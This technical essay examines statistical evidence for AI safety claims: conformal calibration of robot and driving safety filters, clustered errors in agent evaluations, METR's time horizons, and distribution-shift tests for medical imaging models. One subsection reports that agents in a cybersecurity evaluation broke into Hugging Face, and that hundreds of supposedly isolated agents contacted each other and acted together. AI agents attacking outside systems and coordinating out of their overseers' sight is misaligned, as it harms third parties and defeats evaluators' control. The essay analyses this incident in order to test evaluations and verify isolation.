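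Thirty examples is few for a 5% limit on missed dangers. If a fixed system catches 30 dangers out of 30, the binomial bound shows only that it misses fewer than 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues can use so few because their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible sets of calibration examples. With 30 independent examples, the miss rate still exceeds 5% with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so about one team in five would end up with a system that breaks the limit. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 examples, so the marginal guarantee roughly halves the number needed. Luo and colleagues describe a much larger reduction because they compare their method with a general inequality that would require about 600 examples, but that inequality is loose for small error rates.

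The unit here is the scene, a short stretch of recorded driving. Situations within a scene resemble each other, so Luo and colleagues drew one trajectory at random from each. A driver may later meet several dangers in one scene. Each is still exchangeable with the calibration examples on its own, so the 5% limit on misses holds for each, but the misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to a driver who rarely faces more than one danger, but concede that it matters more to a company with a large fleet.

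They tested the system on two public driving data sets, nuScenes and one from Lyft, with roughly 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within the bound, and on nuScenes well under 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. In a second test, a system predicted when a robot gripper would fail to pick up a synthetic object. With the bound set at 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With the bound set at 10%, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms on 4% of good grasps.

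For the driving tests, Luo and colleagues pooled all the data, shuffled them and then split them. Shuffling makes any data exchangeable, so the results confirm the theorem and the code but don't show that future driving will resemble the recordings. The same limit applies to the finding that misses are not highly correlated. The evidence for it is a variance of 0.0014 in the miss rate between splits at a setting of 6%. Luo and colleagues call this very low, but it gives a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the miss rate. Every example also came from a different scene, so the test could not have shown misses clustering within a scene.

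The calculation uses only dangerous examples, so a change in how often danger occurs does not affect the guarantee. The mix of dangers still matters, because if most of the 30 examples involve a car braking ahead, they are poor evidence about cyclists.

### The Jenga robot's thirty runs

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrated a filter on whole runs for three tasks, including one in which a real robot arm pulls a block out of a Jenga tower. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each possible action. These predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one simulation, a car drove into a zone absent from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot. Seo and colleagues therefore trained several small networks to predict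 the next step, and the filter treats a step as dangerous when their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

The threshold comes from held-out runs. Each run's score is a high quantile of its disagreement values instead of the maximum, because one noisy value can raise the maximum so far that unfamiliar steps pass as familiar. If the Jenga robot's next run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, there is at least a 90% probability that no more than 10% of its steps exceed the threshold.

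| Task | Calibration runs | Target share of runs | Position of the threshold among the run scores | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 500 | 95% | 476th | 1.0 points | 93.3% |
| Simulated block plucking | 100 | 95% | 96th | 2.1 points | 91.1% |
| Jenga, real arm | 30 | 90% | 28th | 5.2 points | 80.5% |

The last three columns are calculated from Seo and colleagues' numbers of runs and the Beta distribution of coverage, which they also give. For Jenga, 41% of possible calibration sets would produce a threshold that covers fewer than 90% of runs. Thirty runs can support 90% coverage with 95% confidence if the team sets the threshold at the largest score instead of the 28th smallest. They cannot support 99% coverage even on average, since that takes at least 99 runs. A run counts as covered even if a tenth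 of its steps exceed the threshold, so a 20-second run can include two seconds of alarms.

Raising the threshold makes the filter less cautious, because it lets more unfamiliar steps through. In the simulated car task, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but not missed dangers, because Seo and colleagues by definition have no labelled examples of situations outside their data. Kläs and colleagues made the same objection to using such detectors in a quantitative safety argument.

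The hardware results are still encouraging. The team replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, and it fell in 8% of replays with the new filter and 82% with an older filter that ignored disagreement. Four falls in 50 give an upper limit on the fall rate of about 17% at 95% confidence. This limit applies to similar command sequences on the same arrangement of blocks, which the team did not vary. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot reliably filter commands for a completely different tower, although it can detect that the tower is unfamiliar.

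### Resampling does not create new runs

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) tried to get around the shortage of units by resampling. Their model uses recent camera images to predict the chance that a racing car will still be on the track some frames later. They sort the predictions into bins of similar predicted chances and seek an upper bound on the calibration error in a bin, which is the gap between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that ended safely.

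Each bin supplies only one gap, so there are no others to rank it against. The method therefore draws M new data sets of N cases each from the bin, at random and with replacement, computes the gap for each, and takes the conformal quantile of the M gaps. Given the bin, the resampled sets are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable, and the proof is correct for one more set drawn the same way.

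That next set, however, is another resample of the same data. Mao and colleagues note that the guarantee is relative to the fixed data set, but they also present the interval as containing the true probability of safety. The team chooses M, and more resamples take only computing time. With M = 999,999, the team could use the same argument to certify an error rate of one in a million, even for a bin that came from a single run.

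For example, suppose a bin holds 300 image sequences from each of 20 runs, the predicted chance of safety is always 0.9, and 18 runs are safe throughout while two are unsafe throughout. About 95% of resamples of 1,000 sequences have a safe share within 0.019 of 0.9, so the bound is about 0.02. But even if 90% of runs are safe, as predicted, a new batch of 20 runs has exactly two unsafe ones only 29% of the time. In the other 71% of batches, the safe share differs from 0.9 by at least 0.05.

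Resampling works approximately when each case comes from its own run, the bin contains many more cases than each resample, and the new cases also come from separate runs under the same conditions. The gap then bounds an average over N new cases but not the error of one prediction, because a bin with an average of 0.9 may mix perfectly safe scenes with scenes where the car has an even chance of leaving the track.

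Mao and colleagues write that each calibration example comes from an independent trajectory. For the simulated racing car, this would mean 420,000 runs across the training, calibration, validation and test sets, which is laborious but possible. It is harder to believe for their small physical car, where people labelled over 10,000 images by hand. The earlier version of the work, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), defines an example as a sequence of images up to "some time i" in a run, which allows many examples per run. If examples do share runs, the random split into four sets puts neighbouring examples from the same run in both the validation and test sets. The reported coverage of 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% on the three tasks would then partly measure how well the method predicts runs it has already seen.

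### Using all the frames of a run

Hierarchical conformal methods use every frame but still treat the run as the unit. They require the runs to be exchangeable, and the frames to be exchangeable within each run. The second condition holds if the claim concerns a frame picked at random from the new run, because the team can also shuffle the frames of each calibration run.

With 20 calibration runs and one new run, each run gets 1/21 of the total weight. Each calibration run's share is divided equally among its frames, so each frame in a 500-frame run has a weight of 1/10,500. The new run's scores are still unknown, so its whole share goes to an infinitely large score. The threshold is the smallest value for which the weights of all scores at or below it total at least 95%.

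This works because the new run is equally likely to be any of the 21 runs. If the team knew the new run's scores, the 95% point of the complete weighted list would cover a random frame from a random run at least 95% of the time. Treating those unknown scores as infinite can only raise the threshold.

| Method, at a tolerated error of 5% | Frames above the threshold, out of 10,000 | Guarantee for a new run |
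|---|---|---|
| Count every frame as a unit | 499 | None |
| Weight frames by run | 25 | A random frame is within the threshold with probability at least 95% |
| One maximum per run | 0 | All frames are within the threshold with probability at least 95% |

The weighted method also can't give a finite threshold for a tolerated error below 1/21, because the infinite score would then hold more weight than the tolerated error. Drawing one trajectory per scene, as Luo and colleagues do, is simpler, but it throws away most of the data and makes the threshold depend on which trajectories are drawn.

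The maximum is usually the right score for a collision filter, because one bad moment can cause a crash and errors may well be largest near an obstacle. The weighted method suits quantities that matter on average, such as how often a camera misreads a shelf label.

Groups can also be nested, with runs belonging to a robot and robots to a site, much as the test tasks for a language-model agent belong to families. If all 20 runs used one robot in one building, the team has many frames and runs but only one observation for a claim about other buildings.

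### When the filter changes the runs

A filter tuned on calibration runs changes the robot's behaviour, so later runs may not resemble the runs used to set its threshold. Suppose a robot's first filter is cautious and keeps it slow. The camera images are sharp and the errors are small, so the team sets a small radius for the new filter. The new filter lets the robot go faster and closer to obstacles, where the images blur and the errors grow.

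Jahanshahi and Chen address this by running the robot with its filter, computing the radius, rebuilding the filter with it, and repeating until the radius stops changing. In their example, the same command moves both the robot and the estimate, so commands cancel out of the estimation error. The filter therefore doesn't affect the errors, as they point out, and the first round was already valid. When commands do affect the errors, a stable radius supports the calibration's validity but doesn't prove it, because the last calibration runs still came from the previous filter and the team stopped because successive radii agreed.

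Recording the robot's actions does not solve the problem. Mao and colleagues (2023) distinguish between data from one fixed controller and data that include the actions and can mix several controllers. But whether the car is on the track 100 frames later also depends on what the controller does during those frames. With a new controller, the same images and past actions can lead to an unsafe outcome instead of a safe one, which changes the relation between inputs and correct answers.

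The most dependable remedy is to freeze the final filter and collect fresh runs with it. If the error stays within the radius in all of 59 independent runs, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the error exceeds the radius in fewer than 5% of runs. If the error exceeds the radius in one run, the same claim requires 93 runs in total. If the team adjusts the filter after a failed test, the next test needs new runs.

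An easier remedy is to show that the change was small. The team runs the robot with the old filter and logs what the new one would have done. Given the same starting point and disturbances, a run under the new filter is identical to the old run until the filters first act differently. The total variation distance between the two kinds of run is therefore at most the share of old runs in which the filters' actions differ at any point. Suppose their actions differ in 5 of 500 logged runs that the team did not use for tuning. The upper limit on that share is then about 2.1% at 95% confidence, so a 95% guarantee under the old filter becomes one of about 93% under the new filter.

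The team has to count disagreements per run, because filters that differ in one step per thousand can differ in almost a quarter of 250-step runs. The approach works better for filters that either accept or replace a command than for filters that adjust every command slightly, which may disagree in nearly every run after the radius changes.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) avoids the problem by ending each run at the first override. A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice, and a spill counts as a failure. A world model predicts the chance of a spill, and the robot switches to a fallback plan if that chance is too high. Before calibration, a model that used only camera images put the chance below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

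Kim and colleagues set the threshold on 50 runs in which the unfiltered robot spilled rice, with a target miss rate of 12%. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for a model that also had a touch sensor. In 50 new runs with a full bottle, each version spilled seven times (14%, 95% interval 6% to 27%). The low threshold made the camera-only robot overcautious. With an empty bottle, it carried out the harmless pouring motion in only 18% of runs, compared with 60% for the robot with touch.

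Calibrating on unfiltered runs is valid here because the filter changes nothing before its first override. A filtered run ends in a spill only if the unfiltered run would have spilled and the predicted chance of a spill stayed below the threshold until then. The calibration runs measure how often that happens. But a robot in a kitchen would have to keep working after the override, and the 12% does not cover what it does from then on.

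## Language-model agents whose tasks and runs are not independent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. Evaluators can start one thousands of times for the price of some computing, so they rarely lack runs as the robot teams did. They often lack independent runs, because agent data come in groups at several levels:

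- Evaluators usually let an agent attempt each task several times, and every attempt faces the same difficulties.
- Tasks come in families, such as variants of one data-analysis exercise, and an agent that fails one variant often fails the others for the same reason.
- In real use, one person sends many requests, often in the same style and about the same project.
- Agents that run at the same time may share files, servers or messages, so what one does can change what the others do.

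The level that matters depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the task families in the test, differences from other families don't matter. But a safety case usually needs a claim about work the agent has not yet encountered, which will include new task families and new users.

### Clustered standard errors

Suppose a test has ten families of four tasks. The agent solves all four tasks in six families, and three, two, one and none in the other four, for a total of 30 out of 40. The usual standard error, which treats the 40 results as independent, is 6.9 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of 75% ± 14 percentage points.

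Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a correction from the social sciences. For each pair of tasks in the same family, multiply the two deviations from the average score, then add up the products:

SE² = (usual SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks within a family. The products roughly cancel if results within a family are unrelated, but most are positive if tasks in the same family succeed or fail together. Here they add up to 12.5, which raises the standard error to 11.2 points, 1.6 times the usual figure.

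Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the formula to the company's models on three public question sets.

| Question set | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions on each text) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (each question in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (several questions on each text) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

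The 9,622 questions in DROP give about as much statistical precision as 1,000 independent ones. DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each text, but the correction for dependence is large for DROP and small for RACE-H, so a team can't guess its size from the format of the test.

Later work has found errors of similar size. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Groups can also cross instead of nesting. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had a model answer up to 116 survey questions as each of up to 2,700 fictional people, so each answer shares its question with some answers and its person with others. After correcting for both kinds of grouping, the paper still found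 the large effects, but several small effects of race and age disappeared. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now makes the correction easy by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and puts the real false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. For the ten families in the example, a more careful calculation from the family averages gives 75% ± 27 percentage points, which extends past 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also argues that clustered standard errors are unreliable in small evaluations, and compares them with a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

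### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known measurements of agents. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it predicts that an agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026) models the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task. That is a compromise between counting tasks and counting families.

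METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeats the following steps many times:

1. Draw families at random with replacement, as many as the suite contains.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded horizons. Each family is missing from about 37% of the redrawn suites, so the interval reflects how much the result depends on which families METR included. This method is sound and more careful than those used in most published evaluations.

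Repeated attempts at the same task add little information about an agent's overall success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is about two thirds. Six attempts at one task then give about as much information as 1.4 attempts at different tasks, and the equivalent never exceeds 1.5, however many attempts are made.

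In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and none is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is nearly twice the length of the longest task and depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The curve is also shallow, so a small change in success rate moves the horizon a long way. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, give a slope β of about 0.6. If Mythos Preview has a similar slope, a horizon of 8.5 hours means it solves 41% of 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 55 hours means it solves 68%. On five tasks, that is a difference of between one and two tasks solved.

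The 16 hours in "at least 16 hours" is the point above which METR calls its measurements unreliable, not the statistical lower limit, which is 8.5 hours. A safety case arguing that a model can't carry out a long, dangerous project needs the upper limit, 55 hours, which is the less trustworthy end of the interval.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at just under 12 hours, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 publicly available tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how noisy a small suite is.

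Better results can also lower the fitted 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper and so cross 50% at a shorter task length. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but received a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it solved no tasks of two to four hours.

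The bootstrap does not account for errors in the task lengths. METR (2026) timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the others. METR thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, since overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. A rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR puts little weight on the exact figure.

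### What work the tasks stand for

Resampling families shows how much the horizon would vary if METR drew new families from the same source, but in a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) says that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined". The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and automatically graded. A worker with little background knowledge, such as a new freelancer, should be able to do them from the written instructions. Like most makers of benchmarks, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of the work people do.

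METR's results changed when it removed 15 tasks from the suite and added 73 in January 2026. The horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the horizon's doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Most new estimates were inside the old intervals, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that an independent selection of tasks would give similar results.

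The horizon for other kinds of work differs by far more than the range of any of the intervals. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen. The suite also has no tasks that require the agent to work with a person over several exchanges, although most projects that take people months involve other people.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Performance kept improving on tasks that a program can check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none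 of the designs useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that real work is much messier than METR's tasks and that horizons on it are much shorter. He attributes this to a selection effect, since a benchmark that needs automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks. The criticism is consistent with METR's own list of caveats. But staff at AI companies are also a particular population, and they choose which tasks to give the model, so applying a horizon measured there to other workplaces would also need an argument.

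A safety case also has to name the population for a more practical reason. A case about rare failures needs to show high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, so 300 variants of a few tasks would not be enough. The rule of three also gives 300 for a failure rate under 1%.

### Conformal calibration for agents

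Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a single number, the reliability level, to decide whether a system is good enough to deploy. The evaluator asks the system each calibration question ten times, groups answers that mean the same, and ranks the groups by size. The nonconformity score is the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the system's most frequent answer is right. The reliability level is

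number of questions with score 1 / (n + 1)

For GPT-4.1 on 500 school maths problems this gives 474/501, or 94.6%.

The ten answers to one question resemble each other, but this is not a problem here because together they produce one score per question, as each robot run produces one score in the methods above.

However, the conformal guarantee does not quite cover the reliability level, because the guarantee applies to a level chosen in advance and this one is computed from the calibration data. Mouzouni presents the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer is right, but that is true only on average over calibration sets. He suggests that 50 to 100 human checks are enough. If the true rate is 90% and an evaluator checks 50 answers, the reliability level exceeds 90% in 43% of cases. An evaluator who finds 47 of 50 answers correct would report 92.2%, while the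 one-sided 95% binomial lower bound is only about 85%.

The target coverage was 90%, and the experiments reached 95.6% on the maths problems and 97.6% on a set of open-ended questions. On three other sets, GPT-4.1 reached 83.8%, 79.2% and 70.7%. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to questions that the model never answered correctly in 20 attempts. If more than a tenth of questions are like that, the theorem requires an infinite threshold. The experiments kept a finite threshold, so the guarantee did not apply to them. For the same model on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), the paper first reports coverage of 83.8% and elsewhere about 98%. These figures can't both describe the same quantity, and the higher one may leave out questions the model never got right.

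Mouzouni lists three ways in which exchangeability can break:

- Someone picked the calibration questions by hand, for example to include many difficult ones.
- The developer updated the agent after calibration.
- An adversary chose the new questions after seeing the calibration set.

The paper's results show the size of the first problem. GPT-4.1 has a reliability level of 96.8% on the open-ended questions and 69.9% on a set of programming problems. This difference between question sets is 27 percentage points, whereas the correction for a finite sample of 500 is about 0.2 points. Like the shuffled driving data of Luo and colleagues, the random split of each set could not test whether any of these levels would hold in use. Mouzouni acknowledges this and recommends calibrating on questions from the domain where the system will work.

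For updated agents, Mouzouni recommends running the new version on the same calibration questions. This takes little work, and it is valid if the developers never look at the results while they work on the agent. A change of settings also calls for a new calibration, because the level applies only to a model in one configuration. He excludes adversaries from the analysis, which is a serious gap for agents that read web pages and emails written by strangers.

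Grouping is missing from the list. If the 500 calibration questions come from 25 users, the limit described for robot runs applies to users, and exchangeability alone can certify at most 25/26, or 96.2%, for all of a new user's questions. The experiments used only single questions and answers, despite the title. An agent that works for hours in a shared file system can fail on its tenth task because of something it did on its second. Mouzouni leaves such cases to future work.

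### Agents that share an environment

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them had acted together.

Treating the agents as independent gives an estimated 58% rate of joining the attack, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points. That interval is too narrow, because the agents influenced each other's decisions, so the single run counts as only one independent observation. Another evaluation of the same size might have had no attack at all, or one that nearly every agent joined.

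A clean result can mislead in the same way. If 1,200 isolated agents all behave well, the binomial bound puts the rate of misbehaviour under 0.25%. If the agents were in contact, they count as one observation, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 95%. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents makes the 1,200 equivalent to only about 92 independent agents. Agents that exchange no messages can still be dependent, for example if they all use a server that fails or a model version that changes halfway through, which Mouzouni mentions as a cause of correlated answers.

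Isolation is therefore a sub-claim that needs its own evidence. Network logs are the most direct evidence if they record every channel. Evaluators can also split the agents into groups on separate machines and compare how often each group misbehaves. If 1,200 agents are split into 12 groups of 100, and each agent independently has a 5% chance of misbehaving, the groups will average about five cases, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A group with 20 cases would point to contact between agents or some other shared cause.

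Similar counts in every group are weaker evidence, because coordination may be rare. If none of the 12 groups coordinates, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that a group coordinates is 22%. Lowering that limit below 1% requires 299 separate groups with no coordination, however many agents each contains.

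## Shift tests for medical imaging models

Labelled scans can't be collected on demand the way agent runs can, because a hospital has to wait for patients and then for a specialist to label their scans. But unlabelled scans arrive every day, so the maker of an imaging model can compare them with the scans it used for validation. This is usually done with a two-sample test, which checks whether two data sets could come from the same distribution.

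### Coverage in a new clinic

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, studied how conformal prediction behaves when test images come from a different source than the training and calibration images. Their preprint dates from August 2025, but they first published the work in 2023. They trained classifiers to identify seven skin conditions in images and to detect tumour in small square patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue. The slides came from five clinics. Three supplied the training and calibration patches, and the other two stood in for new clinics.

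On fresh images from the original sources, the prediction sets reached their target coverage. On patches from the two new clinics they fell short, but Mehrtens and colleagues show the shortfall only as a curve. Other studies give figures, all for a 90% target. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports 90.5% to 94.0% coverage on images from the model's own data set, depending on the score, and 65.7% to 76.6% on images from another. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from different devices. The largest drop among these studies was for a kidney-disease model that uses patient records instead of images. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026)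 reports that its coverage was 97% on the original data and 22% to 25% on records from another hospital.

Coverage can also fail without any change of clinic or camera. Mehrtens and colleagues took patches from the original clinics and changed only the proportion that contained tumour, and coverage again missed the target. This is the label shift described in the first section. If the prediction sets cover diseased scans less often than healthy ones, overall coverage falls wherever the disease is more common. The sets for the skin data had this weakness, covering ordinary moles more often than the target and melanoma less often.

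Mehrtens and colleagues recommend resampling or weighting the calibration data if the new frequencies of the diagnoses are known. Calibrating each diagnosis separately avoids the need to know them, because the threshold for melanoma then depends only on melanoma scores. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that such thresholds kept coverage close to its targets when only the class frequencies changed. But every diagnosis then needs its own calibration examples, at least nine for a 90% target, and archives contain few examples of rare diseases.

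### Three ways to compare scans

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three two-sample tests on 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients in California. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 (healthy) to 4. The tests check whether a new sample of photographs differs from the original data, and none of them needs diagnoses for the new sample.

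The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on the model's outputs. For each grade, it plots the cumulative curve of the predicted probabilities in both samples and takes the largest vertical gap between the curves. For large samples of n and m images, the test rejects at the 5% level if the gap exceeds

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

Koch and colleagues test each of the five grades at the 1% level to keep the total rate of false alarms at 5% or less. This raises the factor from 1.36 to 1.63.

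The kernel test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel k is a function that says how similar two images are. The test compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different images from the original data, and y and y′ are different images from the new sample. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero. Koch and colleagues used a neural network as the kernel and trained it to separate the two samples as much as possible.

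The classifier test trains a network to tell old images from new ones, then tries it on images it has not seen. The test statistic is the difference between the network's average outputs on the old and new images. If the network does no better than guessing, the test detects no shift. With equal numbers of old and new images, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. An accuracy of 60% therefore means that the distance is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% doesn't rule out a shift, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

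A permutation test sets the rejection threshold for the kernel and classifier tests. It pools the two samples, then repeatedly shuffles them, splits them again and recomputes the statistic. The test rejects the hypothesis of no shift if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. All images from one examination must stay together during shuffling, or false alarms become more common.

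### What the retinal tests detected

For most of the simulated shifts, Koch and colleagues filled the new sample with patients or images from a single subgroup. For two of the tests, the table gives the share of trials in which the test detected the shift after training on 1,000 images. It also shows how well the grading model performed on each subgroup. Over all images, the model's sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it found, was 0.66, and its accuracy across the five grades was 0.87.

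| New sample contains only | Share of original data | Model accuracy | Model sensitivity | Classifier test, 100 images | Classifier test, 500 images | Kernel test, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 10% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of the lowest usable quality | 40% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 81% | 100% | 42% |
| Women | 60% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 8% | 4% | 18% |

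The sex shift removes all the men, who were 40% of the patients, and so moves 40% of the probability. People can't tell sex from a retinal photograph, but a network can learn to. The classifier test at first rejected no more often than chance, but after training on 30,000 images it detected the shift in 79% of trials. It needed about 2,000 training images to reliably detect a shift to only Latin American patients, who already made up about 70% of the data. The other two tests missed this second shift.

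Detection also depended on the quality of the test. For the image-quality shift, replacing the classifier's 50-layer network with a shallow one reduced the detection rate at 500 images from 100% to 18%. A company that monitors its product with a weak test will therefore see more passes than one with a good test. A pass is informative only if the company also shows which shifts the test would have caught at that sample size.

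The easiest shift to detect was a shift to photographs too poor to interpret, which the original data did not contain. The classifier test needed 100 training images and about 50 test images to detect it. In the first section's terms, this is missing support, whereas the other shifts change only how often existing conditions occur. Software that flags individual unusual images can help with missing support, but it can't detect a shift to women, because each photograph of a woman resembles others in the calibration data.

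*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. Tests on the model's outputs were best at detecting changes in disease frequency, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among X-ray patients, and 25% of changes of mammography scanner with 250 examinations. Kernel tests on general image features detected at least 80% of the scanner changes but fewer than half of the changes in disease frequency. With 1,000 images, combining both kinds of test raised the detection rate above 80% for nearly every shift.

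They then tried to identify the kind of shift in three steps:

1. Estimate the new disease frequency from the model's outputs.
2. Resample the reference images so that they have this frequency.
3. Repeat the test, and attribute any remaining difference to the images themselves.

With 1,000 images, Roschewitz and colleagues' method correctly identified 95% of changes in disease frequency. An ambiguous scan is more likely to show disease where the disease is common, so they are mistaken in saying that a change in frequency doesn't affect the probability of disease for a given image. Their estimate of the frequency assumes that diseased scans and healthy scans each look the same as before, and it can be wrong if either looks different.

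### Detectable changes and harmful changes

The retinal results show only a loose connection between detecting a shift and harm from it. The classifier test always detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases, but the grading model missed fewer referable cases among them and raised only slightly more false alarms. With 500 photographs, the test also always detected the shift to low-quality images, but the grading model's sensitivity did not change and its accuracy fell by only three points.

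Sensitivity varied most between ethnic groups, from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The lower figure comes from only 261 test images. If 14% of them showed referable disease, as in the whole test set, the model found about half of 37 cases, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.66. This is too little data to estimate how much harm a shift towards this group would do.

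Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found that shift tests were also poor predictors of performance loss in business data. Lee calibrated eight supply-chain classifiers on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on data from after July 2020. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Kernel and classifier tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage (0.19 at most). The loss correlated more strongly with how much a model relied on its single most important input, because the other inputs can't compensate if that one changes, as transaction numbers do. This correlation was 0.83 across the eight tasks but only 0.43 when Lee used neural networks, so the measure is unlikely to help much with imaging models.

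A shift test can reject even when the model works as promised. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a kernel test on 789 gene-expression samples from another source gave an MMD of 0.0011 and rejected with p = 0.017. The conformal model made 26 errors on these samples, or 3.3%, which is below the tolerated 5%. The MMD value does not show how much coverage has fallen.

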